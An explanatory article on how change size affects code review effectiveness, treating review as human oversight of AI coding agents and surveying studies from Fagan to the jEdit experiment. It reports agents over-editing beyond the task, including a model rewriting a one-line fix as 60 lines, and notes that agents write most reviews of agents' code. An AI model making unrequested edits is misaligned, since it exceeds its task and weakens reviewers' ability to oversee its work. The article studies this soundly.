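# Code review effectiveness and diff size as a limit on human oversight of AI-written code

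## What does a person check when reviewing an AI agent's code?

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a computer program, usually before the change is added. Programmers have done it in some form since the 1970s, mostly to catch mistakes. People also often use it to oversee coding agents, which are AI systems that read source code, edit files, run commands and propose changes with some autonomy. The size of a change may affect how many problems a reviewer catches.

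### Diffs, tests and merging

A program is text stored in files, sometimes many thousands, which together make up the codebase. Someone who wants to change the program works on a separate copy, so the shared version stays the same until the team accepts the change. A diff shows the lines that differ between the two versions. By convention, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one, so an altered line appears twice, in its old form and its new one. A few unmarked lines around it show its place in the file.

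The author submits the diff, with a short explanation, as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. Tests then usually run automatically. Each test is a small piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer written beforehand. Reviewers read the diff, comment on particular lines and ask for alterations, and the author revises until they approve. The last step is merging. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how Gerrit, a widely used review tool, separates the two kinds of checking. Reviewers critique the change, "verifiers" (people or automatic systems) run the tests, and a project can require a positive score from both before the tool merges anything.

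### One bug fix, two diffs

Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more and charges 5 euros for shipping on smaller ones. A customer complains about being charged for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. The program checks whether the total is more than 50, when it should check whether the total is 50 or more. The owner tells a coding agent to fix this, and the agent proposes the following diff.

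```
 def shipping_cost(total):
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
```

The word "def" introduces a function, a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. This one takes the order total and returns the shipping charge. The diff has two marked lines, and a reader who knows that ">=" means "at least" can check them in a few seconds.

Now suppose the agent makes the same fix but tidies up along the way.

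```
+def amount_due(total):
+    return total + shipping_cost(total)
+
-def shipping_cost(total):
-    if total > 50:
+def shipping_cost(order_total):
+    if order_total <= 0:
+        raise ValueError("invalid total")
+    if order_total >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5
-
-def amount_due(total):
-    return total + shipping_cost(total)
```

There are now twelve marked lines, two of them blank. The agent has renamed "total" to "order_total", moved the function "amount_due" from the bottom to the top, and added a check that stops the program with an error when the total is zero or less. These are unrequested edits, meaning changes that the task neither asked for nor required. The rename and the move don't affect what the program does, but the reviewer has to compare the old lines with the new to learn that. The check makes the program crash when a customer pays for a whole order with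 a gift card, because the total is then zero. Before the change, the program charged that customer 5 euros for shipping.

Suppose three tests check that the shop charges shipping on an order of 49 euros but not on orders of 50 or 80 euros. Both versions pass all three.

Some extra edits are acceptable. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for the company's engineers ("CL" is its word for a proposed change), allows a small cleanup, such as a better variable name, in the same change as a bug fix, but says larger moves and renamings should go in a separate change. Real agents can change much more than the agent in the invented example did. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) defines over-editing as changing more code than a correct solution needs. In one of its examples, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug by deleting five lines and inserting 60, and the result passed the same five tests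 as the one-line fix.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal software review began at IBM with Michael Fagan. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls having teams of engineers read hardware designs after exhaustive testing, and finding that they caught many defects the tests had missed. He moved to software in 1971, tried the same method there, and published it in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*.

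A good team for a Fagan inspection had four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. They went through an overview, private preparation, the inspection meeting, the correction of errors and a follow-up. In the meeting, one member talked the others through the logic, branch by branch, and the team looked only for errors, leaving the question of how to fix them for later. Fagan gave a pace of about 150 lines an hour for inspecting systems code, such as operating systems, and advised stopping after two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

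Few organisations kept this up, because it took a lot of time and required everyone to be in the same meeting. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), open-source projects sent changes round by email until the late 2000s. After that came tools that show a diff with the discussion beside it, and GitHub's pull requests. Review became informal, and people did it at their own desks when they had time. Sadowski and colleagues examined the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer.

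Fagan's teams inspected a finished piece of design or code, whereas today's reviewer reads a change, which Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli call "change-based" review in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. Whoever writes the change also decides how much the reviewer has to read, so when an agent writes it, the agent's editing habits determine the reviewer's workload.

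### What review is for

Reviewers comment more often on ways to improve code than on defects, though many programmers consider finding defects the main reason for review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% put finding defects first. The two researchers also sorted 570 review comments by hand. Only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors, while 29% proposed improvements such as clearer or less cluttered code. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) examined over 1,400 changes made during review in two projects. About three quarters concerned maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and modify the code later, and a quarter concerned what the program does.

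Review can still be useful against defects despite these counts. A single comment that prevents a crash may be worth fifty about naming. In three open-source systems, McIntosh and colleagues estimated that components whose changes got little attention from reviewers had up to five additional defects after release, allowing for factors such as size and complexity, though this is a correlation. But the counts do suggest that finding defects is the harder part of the job. The Microsoft programmers rated it as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of the change.

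Review also gives a second person knowledge of that piece of the code, and it assigns responsibility. A Google book chapter on the company's own practice describes up to three approvals for a change. Another engineer confirms that the code does what the author says and is understandable; an owner of that part of the codebase agrees to include it; and someone qualified in the programming language approves the style. One person can often give all three. Managers at Microsoft made a similar point about transparency, telling Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to change the code "secretly".

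When an agent writes a change, responsibility for it needs more care because the approver may be the only person named on it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source projects generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. But an approval or a comment thread is weak evidence that a person evaluated the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that other agents write most of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

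### Three ways to measure a review

Whether people review large changes worse than small ones depends on what "worse" means, and researchers have measured it in three ways.

Review effectiveness is the share of a change's defects that the reviewer finds. Review efficiency is the number of defects found per hour of reviewing. Baum and colleagues use both terms this way, but Fagan earlier used "error detection efficiency" for what researchers now call effectiveness. Found-defect density is the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed.

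Three invented reviews show how far apart these can drift.

| Review | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Hours | Effectiveness | Efficiency (per hour) | Found-defect density (per 1,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 100 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 75% | 6 | 30 |
| Large change | 1,000 | 40 | 16 | 2 | 40% | 8 | 16 |
| Small, careless change | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 5 | 50 |

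The reviewer of the large change finds the most defects per hour but misses 24. The careless change has the highest density of found defects because its author introduced so many, and its reviewer misses half of them. A manager who wants the most defects found per hour of review might prefer the second row. Someone relying on review to catch an agent's mistakes should care about effectiveness and escaped defects, the ones the reviewer missed.

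Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a count of all defects, including those nobody found. Fagan approximated it by counting the errors that surfaced after inspection. In one insurance company's program, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, later testing found 8 more, and six months of use turned up none, so inspections caught 38 of the 46 known errors, or 82%. If other errors stayed hidden throughout, the true percentage would be lower.

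Found-defect density is available as soon as a review ends, but a high figure can mean either a sharp reviewer or bad code. Fagan's 1976 paper ranks program modules by errors found per thousand lines and treats those at the top as the most error-prone, assuming the inspections were all about equally effective. Anyone who uses density to compare reviewers has to assume instead that the code was all about equally bad.

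### Reading the diff as oversight

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Nobody at the shop thought of an order for zero euros, so no test includes one, and the three tests would still pass if the agent had rewritten the refund rules. The diff marks everything the agent changed in the code, including changes nobody asked for, so the reader doesn't need to guess in advance where the trouble might be. The author's written summary is a poor substitute for the diff. One developer complained to Bacchelli and Bird that people describe one thing and do many more.

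The diff shows every change to the text of the code, but it omits the commands the agent ran while working and unchanged code elsewhere that the new lines may affect. A programmer in the Microsoft survey said that even a small change in unfamiliar files often requires reading much more code than the change contains.

A complete record helps only a person who reads all of it. Google tells its reviewers to look at every line of code they are assigned and to make sure they at least understand what all of it does. For the shop's first diff, that means reading two lines, while the second requires reading twelve, comparing the moved function with its old text, and considering who might have an order total of zero.

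From here it is a short way to a general claim, which has two steps:

1. Reviewers check larger changes less well, in the sense that they find a smaller share of the defects.
2. Unrequested edits make changes larger.

If reviewers are less effective on larger changes, and unrequested edits make changes larger, then every unrequested edit weakens oversight somewhat, even when the edit itself works. Baum and colleagues found experimental support for the first claim, with reviewers more effective on small changes than on larger ones. The second claim is close to arithmetic. The conclusion is less certain, because studies of change size usually compare a small task with a bigger one, whereas the shop's two diffs do the same task. Ten extra lines of renaming and moving may be harder or easier to review than ten lines of new logic.

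One reason to want small diffs is reviewability, or how easily a reviewer can establish what a change does and whether it is acceptable. If that is the only reason, a team has much less cause to care about diff size once people stop reading the code or another AI system, which does not tire, reads it instead. Another possible reason is correctness. Each needless edit is another chance to break something, as in the gift-card example. If small changes are right more often for that reason, they are worth having even when no person will read them.

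## What do records of real reviews show about change size?

The best-known evidence that reviewers check larger changes less well comes from a 2006 study at Cisco Systems. Jason Cohen, founder of the software company Smart Bear, described it in the book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* and concluded that reviewers should read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Programmers still repeat this rule, and people now apply it to code written with AI. For example, the blog post *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* cites the study as a reason to keep pull requests below 200 lines.

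### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

For ten months, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing product, before adding it to the shared codebase. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own summary of the study on AgileConnection, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. That is an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the limit Cohen later recommended, so a few very large reviews probably make up much of the total.

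The developers worked in Code Collaborator, a review tool that Smart Bear sells. It showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the lines, hours and defects in each review. Smart Bear analysed the data and published the book. Its commercial interest matters most for a separate claim, that reviews with its tool find as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. The Cisco study included no formal inspections for comparison. Smart Bear had less to gain from any particular limit on change size.

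The tool's log of defects was unreliable, so the analysts picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. According to the blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which goes through the chapter closely, they defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name would qualify. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but found none in 61% of the reviews.

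The size rule is based on a chart of defect density (defects found per line) against the number of lines under review. Density was often several times the average below 200 lines and fell steeply above that. Smart Bear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes it as almost zero after 400 lines. Another chart plots defect density against reading speed. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, and at more than 450 lines an hour the density was below average in 87% of cases. Smart Bear recommends staying under 300 to 500 lines an hour, which is two to three times the pace Fagan advised for systems code.

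Under these two rules, nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or faster than 400 lines an hour, so a 400-line review should take at least an hour. The summary instead uses the rules to justify a maximum of one hour. Tiredness is a better reason for a time limit such as Fagan's two hours.

The rule is unclear about which lines it counts. MacIver (2016), in *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, found the book persuasive overall but could not tell whether "200 lines" meant 200 added lines or a diff 200 lines long. The online shop's second diff has seven added lines but is twelve lines long. The difference matters most for changes that move or rename code, because the diff shows many lines as both removed and added.

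The white paper claims that reviewers who follow the rules will find 70% to 90% of the defects, which goes further than the charts. That range measures review effectiveness, whereas the density figures from Cisco, by the white paper's definition, include only the defects that reviewers found.

### How dividing by size creates a slope

Found-defect density is the number of defects found divided by the number of lines. A chart of density against lines therefore slopes downward even if the number of defects found is unrelated to size, because the same number of defects is divided by more lines.

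Five invented reviews show the effect. Each reviewer finds four defects. The last two columns give the share of defects found under two assumptions about the total number of defects.

| Lines | Defects found | Found-defect density (per 1,000 lines) | Effectiveness if the code has 80 defects per 1,000 lines | Effectiveness if every change has 5 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 80 | 100% | 80% |
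| 100 | 4 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 25% | 80% |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 13% | 80% |
| 800 | 4 | 5 | 6% | 80% |

The values in the density column fall much like those in the Cisco chart. A density of five looks close to zero on an axis that runs past 100.

Researchers had already met this problem in a neighbouring field. Several had plotted faults per line against the size of a program's components and concluded that components have an ideal size. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, argued that division had produced part of that pattern. They cite a formula by Chayes for the correlation between a ratio and its own divisor when the two original quantities are uncorrelated. For defects and lines it is

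r ≈ −c2 / √(c1² + c2²)

Here r is the correlation between density and size, on a scale from −1 to 1. c1 measures how much the number of defects found varies relative to its average (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and c2 measures the same for the number of lines.

If defect counts and sizes each have a spread equal to their average (c1 = c2 = 1), then r ≈ −1/√2, or about −0.71, which most researchers would call a strong correlation. If the spread of sizes, relative to their average, is twice that of defect counts (c1 = 1, c2 = 2), r is about −0.89. The formula is an approximation and becomes rough when the spread is this large, but the correlation is always negative if defects and size are independent.

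El-Emam and colleagues use figures on smoking to show how misleading this can be. Deaths from lung cancer rise with the number of packs smoked per day, but dividing the death rate by the number of packs makes the lightest smokers appear to be in the greatest danger. They then tested for a size limit without using the ratio. In three commercial systems, they compared models in which the risk of a fault rises steadily with size against models in which it starts to rise only past some threshold, and they found no sign of a threshold. They studied faults in the code, so the result doesn't refute a rule about what reviewers notice, but the same method would suit reviews.

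The argument from division has a good reply. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*, points out that if the number of defects is the same at every size, density really does fall as size grows. The reply is stronger for reviews. Longer changes usually contain more defects, so a reviewer who finds four problems in 50 lines and four in 800 has probably done worse on the 800. This is why effectiveness falls sharply in the fourth column of the table, and the slope is then a symptom of the problem Cohen was worried about.

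The reply assumes that the number of defects grows with the size of the change, which the Cisco data can't confirm. Some large changes are mostly renaming or code copied from elsewhere, and may contain few defects for their length. In the last column of the table, effectiveness stays at 80% throughout. So the chart shows that Cisco's reviewers flagged fewer problems per line in longer changes, but not what share of the defects they missed.

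A fall in defect density also doesn't establish a size threshold. If reviewers find the same number of defects whatever the size of the change, density halves between 100 and 200 lines, again by 400, and again by 800. No point on that curve is special, and where it appears to bend on ordinary axes depends on how the chart is scaled. A team might well gain something by cutting its limit from 400 lines to 200, or from 100 to 50.

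The speed chart has a similar weakness, because it would slope downward even if reviewers found defects at the same hourly rate at every reading speed. Density is defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour. Cisco's reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and 94% of reviews stayed under 20 an hour regardless of size. At a steady 15 an hour, someone who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15.

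That steady rate suggests that size could do harm if reviewers don't spend more time on longer changes. If they find problems at a roughly constant pace and stop after a similar time on every change, they will find a smaller share of the problems in a long one.

### Larger changes get more comments, but fewer per line

Later records support this account, though they mostly measure days instead of reading time. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) covers reviews conducted by email in six projects, including Linux and the Apache web server. Doubling a change from 17 lines to 34 lengthened the review by about 9%, or 1.8 hours. In a commercial project that makes an operating system for routers and switches, reviews of 601 to 800 lines took about twice as many days as reviews of 61 to 80 lines, although they covered ten times as much code. *Do Small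 Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found no relationship between the size of a pull request and the time until someone merged it. None of these figures suggests that a change ten times as long gets ten times the attention, but they are weak evidence about reading time because most of the time they measure is waiting.

Rigby and colleagues also measured what reviewers found. Open-source developers don't log defects, so the researchers counted "issues", meaning each place where a reviewer interrupted the quoted diff to write a comment. These include questions and misunderstandings as well as real problems. The study's statistical model predicts the number of issues directly from the size of the change, which avoids the problem with ratios, and controls for the number of reviewers and everyone's experience. Doubling the size of a change from 17 to 34 lines raised the number of issues by 12%.

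Reviewers therefore raised more issues on larger changes, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in size. If doubling the lines doubles the defects, a 12% rise in issues means that reviewers raised only 56% as many issues per defect. The real drop could be smaller, because the researchers left out patches that nobody answered, and every review in their data has at least one issue by definition. Since the typical review had only one or two, that minimum makes small changes look richer in issues than they were. The model also assumes that every doubling has the same percentage effect, so it cannot show whether there is a threshold at 200 lines.

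The number of reviewers mattered more than the number of lines. Doubling the reviewers was associated with about 46% more issues. This may be partly because difficult changes attract more reviewers, but it fits the idea that attention is the scarce resource.

Larger changes also got less attention in the router project, where developers could invite colleagues to review a change and most invitations were optional. The share of invited reviewers who took part fell as changes grew, most clearly above 600 lines. Comments per 100 lines also fell, but the drop in participation is better evidence because participation isn't divided by the length of the change.

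*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, examined how useful developers at Microsoft found the review comments on their changes. Developers judged a smaller proportion of comments useful when a review contained more files, but the decline became noticeable only at 20 files or more. The reviewer's familiarity with the code seems to have mattered more than size. Developers found a third of the comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the codebase before, and about two thirds by the third time the reviewer saw it. However, usefulness is only a loose measure of defect finding, because few review comments at Microsoft concern defects.

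A more recent figure seems to support the old rule directly. According to *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook page separate from the Google paper of the same name, Mariotto and colleagues (2025) found that across 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects, reviewers detected 66% to 75% of all defects in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. The page presents this as evidence that reviewers do worse on anything larger.

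That conclusion doesn't follow, because the percentage of detected defects in a size range depends heavily on how much of the code is in that range. Suppose reviewers find half of the defects in changes of every size, and 70% of all defects are in changes of 200 to 400 lines. Then 70% of the detected defects will also be in those changes, even though reviewers are no better at finding defects there. To measure effectiveness, we would have to divide the defects detected in each size range by the defects present in that range.

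### Bugs that turn up after the review

Another approach is to check whether anyone later had to fix a bug in code that passed review. If so, the reviewer may have missed it.

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. For each bug fix, they took the lines it removed or altered and traced them back to the changes that had last touched them. By this method, 54% of reviewed changes had introduced a bug, even though most were small. The median change was 34 lines long, after the researchers had excluded the largest 5%, those above 650 lines.

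The researchers included size in their analysis because earlier work had linked large changes to more bugs, and they inferred that reviewers would miss problems in them more easily. But a large change can have more bugs after review simply because it had more to begin with, even if the reviewer caught the same share.

Tracing bugs through lines can also wrongly attribute bugs to unrequested edits. If an agent renames a variable on a line that was already faulty and someone later fixes the bug, the method attributes the bug to the agent's change because it was the last to touch that line. Kononenko and colleagues checked a sample of 429 traced changes by hand and found that 39 involved only formatting, comments or blank lines.

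The largest study of size and later bugs is *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which collected merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects, 133 of them run by the Apache Software Foundation. It kept only the 43% that had a reviewer and dropped those that changed a single file, leaving 330,343 pull requests. The study measures size by the number of files changed, and examines how reviewers spread their comments and which files later needed a bug fix.

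Comments became sparser as pull requests grew. The researchers modelled whether a file gets any comments and, if it does, how many. Each additional file in the pull request cut a given file's odds of getting any comment by about 8.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The effect compounds, so ten additional files cut the odds by about 60%.

Suppose each file in a two-file pull request has a 30% chance of getting a comment, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Adding ten files lowers each file's odds to about 0.17, which is a chance of about 15%. The reviewer then comments on about 1.8 files on average, up from 0.6. The larger pull request has six times as many files but three times as many files with comments, which resembles the pattern Rigby and colleagues found with lines.

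A reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it. For example, someone who checks a simple rename across twelve files has little reason to write anything. The figures show that files in larger pull requests get fewer comments, but they don't show how many of the uncommented files reviewers neglected.

More surprisingly, the share of files with later bugs did not rise steadily with the size of the pull request. Among files in pull requests of two or three files, more than 60% showed a latent bug, meaning that the file's next change was part of a bug fix. The figure was 35.1% in pull requests of exactly ten files and above 59% in those of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context and very large ones demand too much of them, but they don't recommend aiming for ten files.

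If their explanation is right, a change can be split too far, but the evidence for the dip is thin. The overall link between size and latent bugs is very weak, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The published test statistics imply that ten-file pull requests contain at most about 4% of the files in the data, and a few busy projects that routinely make ten-file changes could produce a dip that narrow. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how complex each file is or how often people change it.

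Small pull requests may also look bad because programmers often make them to repair troublesome code, which tends to need another fix soon. That next fix would count against the small pull request, however well someone had reviewed it. "Small" here also means two or three files, which could hold ten changed lines or a thousand. The study excluded single-file changes like the one-line fix to the shop's shipping charge.

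After allowing for the size of the pull request, files with latent bugs had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than files without them. Reviewers probably say more about difficult code, which also has more bugs, so this doesn't mean that comments are useless. But it is a reason not to treat a long discussion as proof that a change is sound.

The proportion of files with latent bugs rose slightly with their position in the list, from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. This might be because reviewers get tired, but review tools usually list files alphabetically, so it could also reflect how programmers name their files. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, more than half of the developers said they don't follow the alphabetical order anyway.

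All of these results depend on latent bugs, which are an imperfect measure of what reviewers miss. If a file appeared in one pull request and the next one to change it was a bug fix, Rahman and colleagues assumed that the earlier review had missed the bug. They recognised bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "crash" in the programmer's description. Two experienced developers checked 384 of these descriptions and agreed with the labels at least 96% of the time, so the method identifies bug fixes well. It is much less certain that a fix concerns the change just before it. The researchers acknowledge that the bug may be years older, or that the fix may respond to a new requirement.

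The data also include only files that someone changed again. This excludes code that worked well enough to be left alone, which helps explain why 57% of the files in the study appear to have had a bug.

Even a perfect count of escaped defects would not measure review effectiveness, because the count depends on how many defects the change contained as well as the share the reviewer missed. If one defect escaped, the reviewer could have found one of two defects or nine of ten. Records of ordinary work almost never include the number of defects present, so Baum and colleagues ran an experiment with code whose defects they already knew.

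## What happens when the number of defects is known in advance?

Researchers who plant defects in a change know how many there are to find, so they can calculate review effectiveness directly, without the artificial slope seen in charts of defect density. The drawback is that participants review code nobody will use, with defects the researchers chose.

### Three changes to a text editor

Baum and colleagues took three changes from the history of jEdit, an open-source text editor for programmers, and added defects to them. The small change let users rearrange the columns in the editor's file browser. The other two changes, A and B, were large. Change A switched various file operations to a new way of running background tasks and contained a lot of moved code. Change B let users combine two search options and had more complicated logic.

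Fifty people completed all three reviews, 46 of them professionals. They saw the old and new code side by side in a web browser and took as long as they wanted. The researchers asked them to look only for mistakes in what the program does, not for untidy code. Everyone began with the small change and then reviewed A and B in random order.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
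| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Complexity | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found (average) | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Effectiveness | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Minutes spent (average) | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |

"Lines shown" is the number of lines of the new version that appeared on screen. It includes a few unchanged lines around each edit, so it differs from the length of the diff. "Complexity" is cyclomatic complexity, which rises with the number of branches, such as "if" statements.

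Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. They also found defects faster in the small change, at about 16 an hour compared with 9 in the large ones.

These percentages depend on which defects the researchers planted, so for their formal test of size they compared a single kind of mistake, swapped arguments. Arguments are the values that code passes to a function, in a fixed order, when calling it. In the small change, a new function expected a column's old position and then its new one, but the code that called it passed the new position first. Each piece looks correct on its own, so the reader has to compare the two to see the mistake.

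The small change had one such swap, and 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found it. Change A had two, and between 32% and 40% of reviewers found each one, depending on which swap it was and whether A was their first or second large review. For example, of the 25 people who reviewed A straight after the small change, ten found the swap in the small change but missed a particular swap in A, and nobody did the opposite. If the two swaps were equally easy to find, the chance that all ten would find only the one in the small change would be about one in a thousand. The other three comparisons gave similar results.

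The participants who finished were probably better than average. Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 24 gave up during the first large change and 13 during the second, and those who left had done worse on the small one. The dropouts can't explain the gap between small and large changes, because the researchers compared the same 50 people on both. If the others had stayed, the results for large changes might have been even lower.

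The setting also differed from ordinary work in other ways. None of the participants had ever contributed to jEdit, and they could not open the rest of its code or ask the author questions. The code had far more defects than usual, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". The count of defects was also slightly off because the researchers had accidentally introduced an error that would have stopped the program from compiling. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a team would miss when reviewing its own code.

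### Defects that span several places

A swapped pair of arguments is a delocalized defect, one that is impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The average results suggest that these defects are especially hard to find in large changes. Reviewers found 76% of the delocalized defects in the small change, 35% in change A and 21% in change B. For all other defects, the figures were 50%, 35% and 41%.

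This comparison is rough because there were only six delocalized defects, but the pattern makes sense. In the small change, the function and the code that called it were in neighbouring pieces of a short page. A longer change can put more code between two such pieces, and the reader has to remember the first when they reach the second. The pattern also means that the formal test, which used only swapped arguments, may overstate how much size matters for simpler mistakes.

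If remembering is the difficulty, people with better memories should find more of these defects. Baum and colleagues gave 45 of the participants a test of working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking. These participants had to remember sequences of letters while doing arithmetic between letters.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare each person's memory score with the number of defects they found. Tau is based on how often, across all pairs of reviewers, the one with the better memory also found more defects. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Tau was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01 for the others. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.24 means that the reviewer with the better memory found more delocalized defects in about 62% of pairs. That is a modest advantage, and some people with high scores found few delocalized defects or none.

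Time spent was more strongly associated with finding defects than memory was. The correlation (tau) between time spent and delocalized defects found was 0.44, and across all defects, reviewers found about one more for each extra 15 minutes they spent. People who take longer may also be more conscientious, so extra time would not necessarily help everyone this much.

It is unclear why reviewers did worse on the large changes. If the changes overloaded people's memories, reviewers with low memory scores should have done disproportionately worse, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this. They concluded that reviewers may instead have put in less effort than the task needed. The prize may have encouraged this, because participants with above-average efficiency entered a draw for 200 euros, which rewarded finding defects quickly instead of finding them all.

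### Reading speed

Reviewers spent about three times as long on each large change as on the small one, but the large ones had between 7 and 16 times as many lines. Calculated from the averages, their reading speed was about 220 lines an hour for the small change, 520 for change B and 1,230 for change A. Records of real reviews also hinted that attention grows more slowly than the size of the change.

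Reviewers seem to miss more defects when they read faster. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which developers review their own work and log every defect, including those found later in compiling or testing. These logs give an estimate of the total number of defects, much like Fagan's. Review speed affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code.

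Baum and colleagues' reviewers read the small change at nearly this speed and found more than half of its defects. But speed alone can't explain their results, because they were equally effective on changes A and B despite reading A more than twice as fast. Moved code may need less time per line. Kemerer and Paulk's developers were also reading their own programs, which is a different task from checking someone else's change.

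Inspection records from NASA give weaker support. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages per hour with those that didn't. Up to 1994, inspections that followed the recommendation found an average of 15.6 defects and the others 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 23 of the later inspections followed the recommendation, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. The records count only the defects that inspectors found, and they cover requirements and designs as well as code.

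A 1997 industrial study by Raz and Yaung measured workload more directly. According to Baum and colleagues, it found that people inspecting software designs were more effective when they had less to review. Designs differ from diffs, but the result is consistent with the jEdit experiment.

### Files at the end of the list

Reviewers may also miss a defect because of where it appears in the change. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change with five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the positions of these two files for about half of the participants. The amount of code stayed the same, so the experiment tests the effect of position, not size.

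One of the defects closely resembles the online shop's bug. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 would get a discount, but the code checked whether the level was more than 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price. The defect was found by 34 of 56 reviewers when this file came first and by 18 of 50 when it came last.

The researchers describe this as 64% lower odds of finding the defect when its file came last. The odds were 34 to 22 (about 1.55) when the file came first and 18 to 32 (about 0.56) when it came last. The probability of finding the defect fell by 25 percentage points, from 61% to 36%.

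Rahman and colleagues restate the result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected. That confuses odds with probability, although the correct figure for this defect, 69%, is close. More importantly, they leave out the other defect, for which the experiment found no reliable effect. In that defect, the code that set the shipping charge for the United Kingdom lacked a "break", the instruction that stops the program from running on into the next case, so it doubled the charge. Reviewers found this defect 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

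Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the missing "break" was easier to spot because it departs from a familiar pattern, whereas finding the discount error requires comparing the code with its documentation. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and two defects are too few to test it. But it fits the jEdit results, in which detection in large changes fell most for defects that required comparing two places.

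Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. After the researchers revealed the defects, 73% said the position of the discount error had not affected whether they found it. Reviewers who don't notice their attention fading are unlikely to correct for it.

A larger diff can therefore harm review indirectly. In an alphabetical list, an unrequested edit to a file whose name comes early pushes the requested edit further down. The experiment did not test longer lists, so it is unclear how much worse review of the twentieth file would be than review of the fifth.

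### Is it size or something else?

Fatigue is probably not the main reason reviewers did worse on jEdit's large changes. They did tire, spending 30 minutes on the first large change and finding 3.7 defects, then spending 21 minutes on the second and finding 3.0. But they had been reviewing for only about eight and a half minutes when they started the first large change, and they still found only about 39% of its defects, compared with 59% in the small change. The small change always came first, so practice should have helped with the large ones, if anything.

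The order in which reviewers saw the pieces of a change is also an unlikely explanation. Baum and colleagues showed each large change in different orders, some grouping related pieces and others scattering them. Reviewers tended to find more defects per hour when related pieces were together and each file stayed whole, with a median of 8.7 compared with 5.5 for a poor order. But the comparison included only 18 people, and the difference could be due to chance.

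Complexity is much harder to rule out. The large changes had more branches as well as more lines, and the researchers did not try to separate the two. Comparing A with B suggests that line count alone does not predict effectiveness. A had twice as many lines, B had more complicated logic, and reviewers found 35% of the defects in both. The extra lines in A may have made little difference because so many of them were moved code, or effectiveness may stop falling once a change is large enough. The comparison is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it covers only two changes and their defects differed.

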